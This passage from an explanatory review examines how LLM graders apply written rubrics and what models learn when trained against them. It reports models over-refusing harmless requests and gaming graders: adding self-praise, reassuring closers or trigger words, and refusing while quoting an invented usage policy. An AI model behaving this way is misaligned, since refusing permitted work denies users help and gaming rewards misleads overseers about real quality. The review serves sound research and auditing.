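This protection did not depend on anyone reading the rubric. One criterion covers treating people differently because of their demographic group, but none records which group benefits, so the reward could penalize unequal treatment but could not directly favor the stereotype. For the same reason, a rubric-based reward cannot directly learn a good preference that the rubric's writers left out. Gaebler and colleagues raise the related concern that training may push a model toward behaviors that the rubric omits.

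Their other main limitation is the training method. They selected replies from fixed candidates, so the models could not search for new replies that exploit the grader, as they can in ordinary reinforcement learning. The visible weights were also the entire reward, whereas OpenAI's rule-based rewards are added to the score of a separate learned reward model.

An outside auditor needs more than a published constitution. Finding Gemma's error took a named criterion, a fitted weight and a text that specified whether the weight should be positive or negative. Published specifications usually supply only the text. Gaebler and colleagues released all three, along with the grader's reasons and the rankings, so that others can refit the weights.

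### Faults in rewards that nobody can read

OpenAI's first model trained on human safety data refused every harmless request, a comparable fault, but there was no named criterion to expose it. Mu and colleagues discovered the refusals only after the reinforcement learning run. The model also earned a perfect safety score, so a team that measured only safety would have considered it a success.

This happened because OpenAI had asked annotators to collect varied replies without specifying how often the comparisons for harmless requests should include a refusal. The team corrected the data by adding a refusal, from a list of about 50, to every such comparison as a bad example, and retrained the model. In human evaluations, the corrected model still refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the model trained with rule-based rewards.

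The team could have caught this earlier without written rules by comparing the learned reward model's scores for refusals and helpful answers before training, but someone would have had to think of that check. A list of rules makes the check obvious because it includes "refuses" as a fault in replies to harmless requests.

Readable rules can still be poorly balanced. In Mu and colleagues' experiments, models trained with hand-set weights generally refused more harmless requests than models trained with fitted weights. But a faulty rule is quicker to correct, since a better grading prompt applies to all the data at once.

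Another option is to work out a rubric from the learned reward model. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe ARGO, OpenAI's method for doing so. One language model proposes rubrics. A second, the judge, uses a rubric to estimate the probability q that one reply is better than another, and the learned reward model supplies its own probability p for the same pair. Reinforcement learning then favors rubrics that keep the average of this quantity low:

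p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when the two probabilities match. If p is 0.8, it is about 0.19 when q is 0.5 and 0.83 when q is 0.2.

When a judge applied the rubric recovered from a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, its choices matched the reward model's on about 76% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An auditor who treated the rubric as the reward would therefore be wrong about roughly one pair in four. Some of the 76% agreement probably comes from the judge's own preferences among replies, which it would have with any rubric. Rubrics fitted directly to users' raw choices reached only about 64%, probably because those choices are noisier.

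The rubrics still revealed questionable preferences. One described concrete output as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies" and listed preferences for a confident tone and for accepting the user's premise. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should avoid sycophancy, so here too a public text lets a reader recognize the preference as a fault. A rubric for a reward model that judged web pages ranked appearance above function, and the reward model preferred an attractive page with broken buttons.

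Sodhi and colleagues also trained rubrics on a reward model for experts who knew OpenAI's policies. As accuracy rose, these rubrics lost most of their explicit weights and score limits and left the judge to combine the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained models on rubrics. Sodhi and colleagues could not say whether editing a recovered rubric and training on it would reliably remove an unwanted preference. The sycophancy penalty is encouraging, though Gaebler and colleagues wrote their rubric from a constitution instead of recovering it from a reward model.

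### Judges and graders

Lawyers have long had to explain how written rules can matter when officials decide what the rules mean. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that general words have an "open texture", meaning that they are clear in standard cases but unsettled in borderline ones. A ban on vehicles in a park covers an ordinary car, but it doesn't settle whether roller skates are allowed, so a judge has to decide.

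Hart used games to argue that the law is more than whatever judges decide. A scorer's ruling may be final, but players can still call it a mistake, because the scoring rule exists independently of the ruling. If the scorer ignored the rule often enough, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

A grader's verdict goes into the reward even if it is wrong, just as a scorer's ruling counts in a game. A published criterion lets outsiders point out when the verdict is wrong. If graders often depart from the text in clear cases, the reward depends on their discretion rather than on the criterion. Researchers can measure how often this happens.

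Written law also restrains judges through institutions. Judges usually have to give reasons, and the losing side can often appeal to a different court. Graders have these features only in part:

| | OpenAI's rule-based rewards | Rubric from Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec Evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the grader | Training | Training | Testing |
| Does it give reasons? | No, only a probability of "yes" | Yes, and the researchers released them | Yes, with a score from 1 to 7 |
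| Is it separate from the model it grades? | Yes, but from the same developer | No | Mostly, but GPT-5 Thinking also graded itself |
| Who can challenge a verdict? | The developer's researchers | Anyone with the released data | The developer's researchers, while checking rubrics |

The closest thing to an appeal is OpenAI's procedure for checking the rubrics in its tests. Researchers wrote sample replies, people labeled them as compliant or not, and the grader scored them. Where the grader and the label disagreed, a reviewer decided whether the rubric, the grader or the labeler was at fault. As in an appeal, the decision can go against either side. But the developer runs the review, and users who receive a bad reply have no part in it.

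Mistaken verdicts are also hard to correct in time during reinforcement learning, because each verdict starts changing the model almost at once and reversing its effects may require another training run. Gaebler and colleagues scored all their candidate replies before training began, so they could in principle have corrected mistaken verdicts first.

Unlike a human judge, a grader can be run again with one detail changed, so an auditor can learn more about what affects its decisions. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that discrimination is hard to prove partly because people often don't know why they made a decision and construct their reasons afterwards. A grader's written reasons may be no more reliable, but an auditor with access to the grader could delete the last sentence of a refusal and see whether the verdict on "judgmental"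 changes.

Kleinberg and colleagues also explain that when an algorithm has an explicit objective, a court doesn't have to guess what the company was looking for. If a company trains a hiring algorithm to find people who will bring in the most revenue, the court can ask whether revenue was a reasonable goal. Published criteria allow the same question about a language model, but only in part, because the model's equivalent objective is the whole reward, including the grader and the weights.

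Their argument depends on the law requiring companies to store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and to make it all available for examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

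## Whether graders apply the criteria as written

Researchers can test how much the grader matters before any training by keeping the criterion and the reply fixed, changing the grader and checking whether the verdict changes. If it rarely changes, an auditor can work out most of that part of the reward from the criterion and a sample of replies. If it often changes, the auditor also needs the grader. Results so far depend on the kind of criterion. Large graders are usually right about whether a reply contains an apology, but they often disagree about whether it complies with a long specification.

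### Accuracy on narrow rules

Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on the 518 replies they had labeled by hand. The largest was about the size of GPT-4, and the others took roughly 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% as much computing power to train. The last three columns below show how often the total reward ranked a flawed reply above an ideal one.

| Grader | Propositions judged correctly | Wrong order, hard refusals | Wrong order, soft refusals | Wrong order, requests to answer |
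|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

These models date from 2024, and the smaller ones are weak evidence about the graders a leading developer would use now. But they show that the same propositions can produce very different verdicts from different graders. On whether a reply adds anything to a brief refusal, accuracy was 92% for the smallest grader, 8% for the next, 10% for the third and 89% for the largest. Random error doesn't explain 8% accuracy on a yes/no question. That grader may have been giving the same answer to almost every reply, or applying the proposition backwards.

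The largest grader's accuracy also varied by proposition. It was 99.6% for threats, 91.2% for judgmental language and 82.9% for whether a reply fully answered the request. The team had tuned the prompts on these same replies, so accuracy on new ones may be lower.

The choice of grader also affected the trained model. When the team trained a medium-sized model with each grader under the same rules, larger graders led to fewer refusals of harmless requests, while safety stayed about the same. Refusal style was worst with mid-sized graders.

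A prompt that calls for a hard refusal has 20 features, but five are calculated from the other 15, so the grader makes only 15 judgments. If the largest grader got each one right 93.6% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 15 right in 0.936^15, or about 37%, of replies. The true share is probably higher because errors probably cluster in the same replies, which leaves more replies with none. A reply that declines and then half-answers could confuse the grader about "refuses", "partially complies" and "additional content" at once, while "I can't help with that" is easy to grade on all three. Even so, the share of replies without errors can't exceed 83%, the grader's accuracy on the hardest of the 15 features.

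Most errors don't change which reply scores higher, as the low rates of wrong ordering show. An error on a proposition with a small weight rarely closes the gap between a good reply and a bad one, and an error that affects both replies equally cancels out. A shift in probability from 0.55 to 0.45 also counts as a full mistake in the accuracy figures, though it changes the reward by only a tenth of the weight. However, the test pairs were easy, because the team had planted the flaws deliberately and confirmed them with its own rule-based grading. Errors matter more when two replies are almost equally good.

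Errors can also arise before the grader sees any rule, when an automatic system decides what kind of reply the request calls for. Human annotators agreed with 85% of its decisions that the model should answer, 90% of those for hard refusals and 96% of those for soft refusals. A request in the wrong category gets the wrong rules, so training may reward a refusal where the policy asks for an answer.

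Newer graders score below 93.6% on harder criteria that nobody has tuned for them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three inexpensive models from current families on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with yes/no criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the physicians' majority judgment 70.4% of the time, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 76.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.6%.

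### Three graders and one specification

Broad principles leave more room for disagreement. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 5,000 replies by OpenAI's models against OpenAI's entire Model Spec. Claude flagged 48.1% of the replies as non-compliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini. Pairs of graders agreed on 67.5% to 76.8% of the replies, with an average of 72%.

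Some of that agreement is luck. If each grader flagged 40% of replies at random, two of them would both flag 16% and both pass 36%, so they would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieve:

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The scenarios forced a choice between values, so kappa would probably be higher for ordinary conversations.

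The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most to different readings of the Spec, not to carelessness. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 passed the reply because it contained no false statements, but Claude flagged it because leaving out well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. In another case, the model explained how banks assess loans, using a made-up example. Claude passed this as educational, while o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer that the model was not a financial professional. Claude was the strictest grader overall but more lenient than o3 in the second case, so an auditor can't correct for these differences with a single adjustment for strictness.

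Some of the problem is in the Spec's text. The five OpenAI models all failed in 0.7% of the scenarios where their replies were most alike, but in 9.7% of those where their replies differed most. If five different replies all break the rules, no possible reply may satisfy the rules. For example, the Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information, and these instructions conflict on some research questions.

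The 9.7% failure rate includes only replies that at least two of the three graders flagged. If one flag is enough, the rate rises to 49.4%. When a developer trains with only one grader, no other graders can outvote its unusual readings of the Spec, and an auditor who reads only the Spec can't tell which readings those are.

### The same criterion in other words

A grader that follows a criterion's meaning should give the same verdict when its wording changes. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using records of AI agents' actions and a policy for deciding whether each agent had acted safely. They had a language model reword the policy and used only versions that three annotators agreed had the same meaning. Graders sometimes change their verdicts even when the same prompt is repeated, so they subtracted this noise. They also replaced a strict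 policy with a lenient one, which should change many verdicts.

| Grader | Verdicts that change on a rerun | Extra changes after rewording | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

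Restructuring the policy's sentences had the largest single effect, changing an extra 10.4% of Gemini's verdicts. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's. But every grader reacted several times more strongly to the lenient policy than to meaningless changes, and all but one of more than 500 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. The graders clearly used the policy's content, and these figures don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that graders react about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable of the five, showed no effect of rewording beyond its ordinary noise.

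The consistency of scores depends on the rubric as well as the grader. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics that six methods had produced for use across many prompts. DeepSeek-V3 scored replies with each rubric and with a paraphrase of it. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if paraphrasing leaves the order of the replies unchanged, ranged from 0.37 to 0.70. Agreement among DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-235B ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. An auditor could therefore paraphrase a developer's rubric to test how much the scores depend on its wording, even without knowing the right verdicts.

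Developers can reduce this sensitivity. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4o-mini with reordered and reworded rubrics. Converting the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusting the distribution of scores made the results more stable. The benefit was smaller for short rubrics that were already clear.

The numbers in a rubric cause a similar problem. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the scales in scoring rubrics so that 1, not 5, meant "excellent". They then converted each score s back to the usual scale as 6 − s and compared it with the grader's original score. Gemma 4 31B gave the same score to 97.7% of news summaries when it repeated the task with the original scale, but to only 80.8% after the reversal. GPT-5.4's agreement with its original scores fell from 86.2% to 81.9%. Across seven graders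 and five benchmarks, the reversal lowered agreement by more than two percentage points in 30 of 35 combinations. Larger models did not always do better, since the larger of two Qwen3.5 models did worse than the smaller on four of the benchmarks.

Yes/no criteria avoid numerical scales, but graders can still record the opposite of the correct verdict. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a criterion that a reply meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a reply failed because it asked for more information, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna made the same error without giving an explanation. An auditor could catch Haiku's mistake by reading its explanation, but a reward based only on verdicts would include both errors.

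Han and Kim also tested whether clearer wording would help. They had a language model rewrite the clauses on which five current graders disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On HealthBench, where alpha was only about 0.38, the rewriting had no detectable effect on agreement among graders. The model that rewrote the clauses had no information about which reading the experts had in mind, so its wording could have led all five graders to the wrong one. Agreement among graders is therefore weak evidence that they apply a criterion as its writers intended.

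### Verdicts that depend too little on the reply

A grader would fail more basically if it barely used the reply. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a classifier to predict a grader's verdicts from the criteria, without the replies or the conversations. The classifier did better than chance on medical conversations and research questions. This doesn't by itself count against the grader, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If a criterion requires the correct starting dose of a particular drug, most replies will fail it, and a perfect grader's verdicts would be easy to predict too.

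Two further experiments are more worrying because the grader's verdict often failed to change as it should have. In the first, the team had a model write one reply that met a criterion and one that violated it, and the verdict changed correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, the team kept the reply and reversed the criterion, and the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one model's replies and 32.2% for another's.

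All these verdicts came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024. Another small model wrote the altered replies and criteria, and some may not have been true opposites, even though the researchers checked them. Weng and colleagues' newer graders responded consistently to a real change of policy, so the result probably applies more to weak graders than to graders in general. It's still a useful warning for auditors, because a developer can publish an excellent rubric but apply it with a small model to save money.

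### Strictness and new versions

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, used methods from research on human examiners to study twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen. The models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national exam, and all but one also scored 1,400 English essays. On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B gave 30 points more than the human reference on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 189 fewer. But every model's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with human scores. Correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness, so a developer could report similar correlations for two graders with very different standards.

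In training, replies to the same prompt are compared with one another, so a grader that takes 100 points off every reply does little harm. With a pass mark, the same deduction can turn a pass into a fail. At a threshold of 600 points, 56% of all essays in the sample passed under the human reference but failed under Amazon's Nova Lite. An auditor who measures compliance as the share of replies above a threshold has the same problem.

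In all five model upgrades that Sunkavalli examined, the new version graded more or less strictly than the old one. Scores fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. A developer that upgrades its grader can therefore change the enforced standard without editing the rubric. Re-scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes reliably. However, this check requires access to the old version, and Claude Sonnet 4 became unavailable partway through the study.

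Paraphrasing the instructions also changed the order of graders from most lenient to strictest in English (rank correlation 0.56), but hardly changed it in Portuguese (0.89).

### What a named score can hide

A score can also contain information about things other than the feature it is named after. This is called concept leakage, and it is a known problem with concept bottleneck models, a type of neural network meant to be easy to explain. A bird classifier of this type first scores an image on several named features, such as "has a red crown", and then chooses a species using only those scores. People can read and correct the scores. But if the scores are probabilities, the network can learn to encode other clues in them. It might output 0.03 for "red crown" on one species and 0.07 on another, though neither has a red crown. The last step of the network can use this difference to tell the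 species apart, while a person reading the scores would learn only that neither bird has a red crown.

OpenAI's rule-based rewards are computed as a weighted sum of probabilities, each estimating how likely it is that a response has a named trait, such as being judgmental. Suppose a grader gives a polished refusal 0.02 for "judgmental" and a clumsy but equally polite one 0.08. With a weight of −3, the clumsy refusal scores 0.18 points lower, so a rule about judgmental language rewards polish. Rounding each probability to yes or no would remove the difference, but it would also treat borderline cases like clear ones.

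OpenAI did not train its grader to pass on such clues, but the procedure for fitting the weights would use any that were present, because it checks only whether the total reward ranks the replies correctly. The smallest grader judged most propositions wrongly, yet the reward built on it put only 5.2% of pairs for hard refusals in the wrong order. The grader's probabilities apparently held useful information that its yes/no answers lost. That information may have been about the named properties, on a badly calibrated scale, so the result is compatible with leakage but doesn't demonstrate it.

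The closest direct evidence concerns the halo effect, in which a grader's overall impression of a piece of work influences the score for each part. Sunkavalli's graders scored the Brazilian essays on five skills. Even after adjusting for essay quality and grader strictness, the scores for different skills had an average correlation of 0.26. A high score for grammar may therefore partly reflect a good argument.

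Asking about each skill in a separate prompt roughly halved the effect in six of the cheaper graders, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16. This supports OpenAI's decision to evaluate each proposition separately. But *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that splitting a rubric into criteria consistently gave less accurate scores than using it whole. The study compared five grading methods on four benchmarks with expert scores, using five language models. Separate prompts may make each named score easier to interpret but the total less accurate, and a developer that cares mainly about the total will be tempted to stop using them.

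### Human graders disagree too

People also disagree about how to apply written criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch's work allows a direct comparison on six sets of material that several people had rated. The figures below are weighted kappas, which penalize large differences between scores more than small ones. The graders are the three inexpensive models from the HealthBench test and Jev, a classifier that outputs only probabilities.

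| Material | Graders with one another | Graders with human label | One human with the other humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns of dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

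The graders matched the human label about as well as one person matched the others, or slightly better, except on the essays, where they did worse. The comparison favors the graders a little, because the label they were compared with averages one more rating than the one each person was compared with, which makes it less noisy. The essay result may understate how well the graders did, since the human raters had the benchmark's original instructions while the graders had a version the researchers wrote.

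Trained examiners are harder for models to match on essays. On the English essays in Sunkavalli, the two human raters differed in average strictness by about 1% of the scale, while the most lenient and strictest models were 15% to 33% apart. The two humans' scores correlated at 0.62 to 0.77, and the best models' scores correlated with a human rater's at 0.51 to 0.69. In both sets tested for the halo effect, no model showed more of it than the more susceptible human. Dev and colleagues report that language models matched or beat non-expert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

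These comparisons are a good argument against replacing graders with ordinary annotators. They don't help an auditor who has only the criteria, because human disagreement is further evidence that the wording doesn't determine the verdicts. The trained examiners' consistency probably comes partly from their training as well as from the rubric.

Graders also tend to make the same mistakes. On every kind of material in the table, they agree with each other more than with the human label. When Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the errors about which Jev was most confident, 96% of the other graders' verdicts repeated them, whereas about 50% would have done so if the errors had been independent. An auditor who re-scores replies with a second grader can find mistakes that the two graders don't share, but needs human labels to find the ones they do share.

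## What models learn when trained against a rubric grader

The grader tests described so far used fixed sets of replies. During training, the model's replies shift toward whatever earns more reward, which can include bad replies that the grader wrongly accepts. A grader can therefore pass a check before training and do much worse later, even if neither the grader nor the rubric has changed.

### How training finds a grader's mistakes

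Suppose a model writes 16 replies to a prompt, and none of them meets a certain criterion. The grader gives undeserved credit to 5% of such replies, so the chance that at least one of the 16 gets it is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. A widely used training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then compares each reply with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

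If this criterion is the whole reward, and one reply wrongly gets 1 while the other fifteen get 0, that reply has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. Training makes the wrongly credited reply more likely, just as it would if the credit were deserved.

The grader's random mistakes mostly cancel out over many replies. But if the grader is wrong whenever a reply contains a certain phrase, the model learns to use that phrase more often, and the grader's error rate rises far above 5%.

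Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such mistakes, mostly in mathematics and code. For random errors, the average difference in reward between a good reply and a bad one is

1 − (share of bad replies accepted) − (share of good replies rejected)

If a grader accepts 20% of bad replies and rejects 10% of good ones, the average reward for good replies is 0.7 higher than for bad ones, instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. But a Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed.

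Errors that a model could trigger did more damage. On arithmetic tasks, a model trained with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reached 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a correct checker. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a checker's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of its robustness during training.

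### The same rubrics with a weak and a strong grader

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, tests this for rubrics. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, they trained the model once with a weak grader and once with a strong one, and kept everything else the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 re-scored the replies but did not influence training. The panel used the same criteria and instructions as the graders, so any difference in scores came from the graders.

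Before training, the team compared several candidate graders' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on replies to 1,000 prompts in each domain. "Wrong credit" is the share of all verdicts in which the grader marked a criterion as met but the panel disagreed.

| Grader | Agreement, medicine | Wrong credit, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong credit, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
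| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. GPT-4o-mini is old, but they note that cheap graders are still common because strong ones cost much more to run.

They then measured how much of the credit the model gained during training was undeserved. Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test prompts. For each criterion, N is 1 if the training grader gives credit now but did not 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject the credit. With w as the criterion's weight, the exploitation rate is

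(sum of w·N·J) / (sum of w·N)

For example, if a model gains credit for criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one weighted 3, the rate is 3/10, or 30%.

| Training grader | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

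The weak grader's rates were high from the start partly because this measure includes only criteria whose verdicts have just changed. Many of those criteria are borderline, so chance differences between two replies can flip the verdict. This means the initial 39% is not comparable with the 10.3% in the earlier check. The rise in the rates is better evidence of reward hacking than their level.

A rise could also occur without reward hacking if real improvement slowed and chance errors made up more of the new credit. But HealthBench, an outside benchmark, suggests that the model trained with the weak medical grader got worse later in training. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The model trained with the strong grader scored 0.316 at step 450. By this measure, training with the weak grader still improved the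 model overall.

A check against human labels would have given little warning that training against the two graders would produce very different results. Medical and science experts had judged whether replies by older GPT-4 models met about 3,200 criteria in each domain. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the graders against these labels with macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally and is 100 for perfect agreement. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both domains, four to six points above GPT-4o-mini, which scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

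The panel members also scored about 80, no better than GPT-OSS-120B, so the panel may sometimes be wrong when it rejects credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave. The panel's verdicts are much more useful for comparing the two graders than for estimating exactly how often either is wrong.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) shows how much such estimates can depend on the reference. It tests rubrics on tasks that can't be completed as asked, where a good rubric should reward an honest answer over one written to exploit the rubric. Three configurations of the reference checker gave exploitation rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7% with the same 45 rubrics, replies and grader scores.

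Mahmoud and colleagues reduced the risk of overcounting by requiring all three panel members to reject a credit, but three models can share a mistake. They also did each run only once. When they repeated the weak medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. These models are still small compared with leading chatbots. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used one larger than 32 billion parameters. A larger model might find subtler mistakes, but its developer could probably also afford a better grader.

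### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The team used GPT-5.4 to explain why the grader was wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model to sort the explanations into categories. The examples below are invented to illustrate those categories.

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for at least three symptoms, and the reply lists two |
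| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why a patient should stop taking a drug, and the reply only says to stop |
| Matching the topic but not the claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and the reply only says that blood changes in pregnancy |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The proportions also hardly changed during training, so the model seems to have exploited more of the same weaknesses instead of finding new kinds.

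The grading instructions prohibited the first kind of error by telling the grader to mark a criterion as met only if the reply met every part of it. An auditor who had read the grader's full prompt as well as the rubric might therefore have been even more confident that partial answers received no credit.

The instructions also contained an exception that someone reading only the rubric would miss. If a criterion introduced a list with words such as "for example" or "including", the reply didn't have to cover the whole list. A criterion that appears to require five items might therefore require only one, even if the grader makes no mistake.

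### A known bias behind an unchanged rubric

Graders can also reward features that the rubric doesn't mention. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL to study this. One grader scores each reply against the rubric. A second grader checks for a single feature, such as self-praise, and the reward is

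rubric score + 0.5·b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The researchers thus know exactly how the reward departs from the text.

They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medicine. Each set had its own rubrics, which stayed the same whichever feature earned the bonus. Four features and two sets of prompts made eight settings, and the model exploited the bonus in six.

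| Prompts | Feature that earned the bonus | What the model learned to do | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | End with polite or reassuring remarks | Step 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | End with phrases such as "feel free" | Step 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | Repeat forms of "empower" | Step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | Arrange replies in three parts | Step 301 |
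| HealthBench | Self-praise | Add that the reply meets the user's needs | Step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | Add that the reply follows the instructions | Step 478 |

The model usually exploited a bonus sooner if the feature it rewarded was common in good replies early in training. Good medical answers often end with a friendly line, so ordinary training makes such lines more common and the bonus then makes them more common still. Self-praise appeared more often in bad replies, which delayed its spread. This pattern comes from only six runs. In the two settings without exploitation, the researchers suspect that the model produced the feature too rarely to learn that it earned a bonus.

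The self-praise bonus lowered scores the most. On an instruction-following benchmark, rubric training without a bonus raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 23.7. On HealthBench, the score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus and fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus.

An auditor who read only the rubric, however carefully, would have had to give the 33.3 model and the 23.7 model the same assessment, because no criterion mentioned self-praise. Reading a sample of the replies would have revealed the habit. Wang and colleagues also built a system that looks in training logs for when the habit begins.

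The bonus was large and easy to isolate, whereas real graders probably have many weaker, overlapping biases. Changing the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0 did not affect the order in which the model found the features. The experiment was not designed to measure how common such biases are in the graders that developers use.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a shortcut nobody had planted. They taught small models to grade like GPT-OSS-120B and used one to train Llama-3.1-8B. The trained model learned to refuse a request, quote a usage policy it had made up to forbid that request, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. GPT-OSS-120B gave these replies high scores. On a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, the trained Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

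The grading prompt already included a rule against replies designed to win high scores, because the team had seen the problem in earlier tests, but the rule did not stop the shortcut. The strong grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment was also GPT-OSS-120B, so this result makes its record there less reassuring. The detailed rubrics may have protected it in that experiment, or training may have ended before the model found a similar weakness.

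### When the grader follows an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that faithful grading can still produce worse replies. They compared replies from the medical model trained with the strong grader to those from the original model. The three models on the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged general quality without it.

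Without the rubric, the panel rated each reply from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

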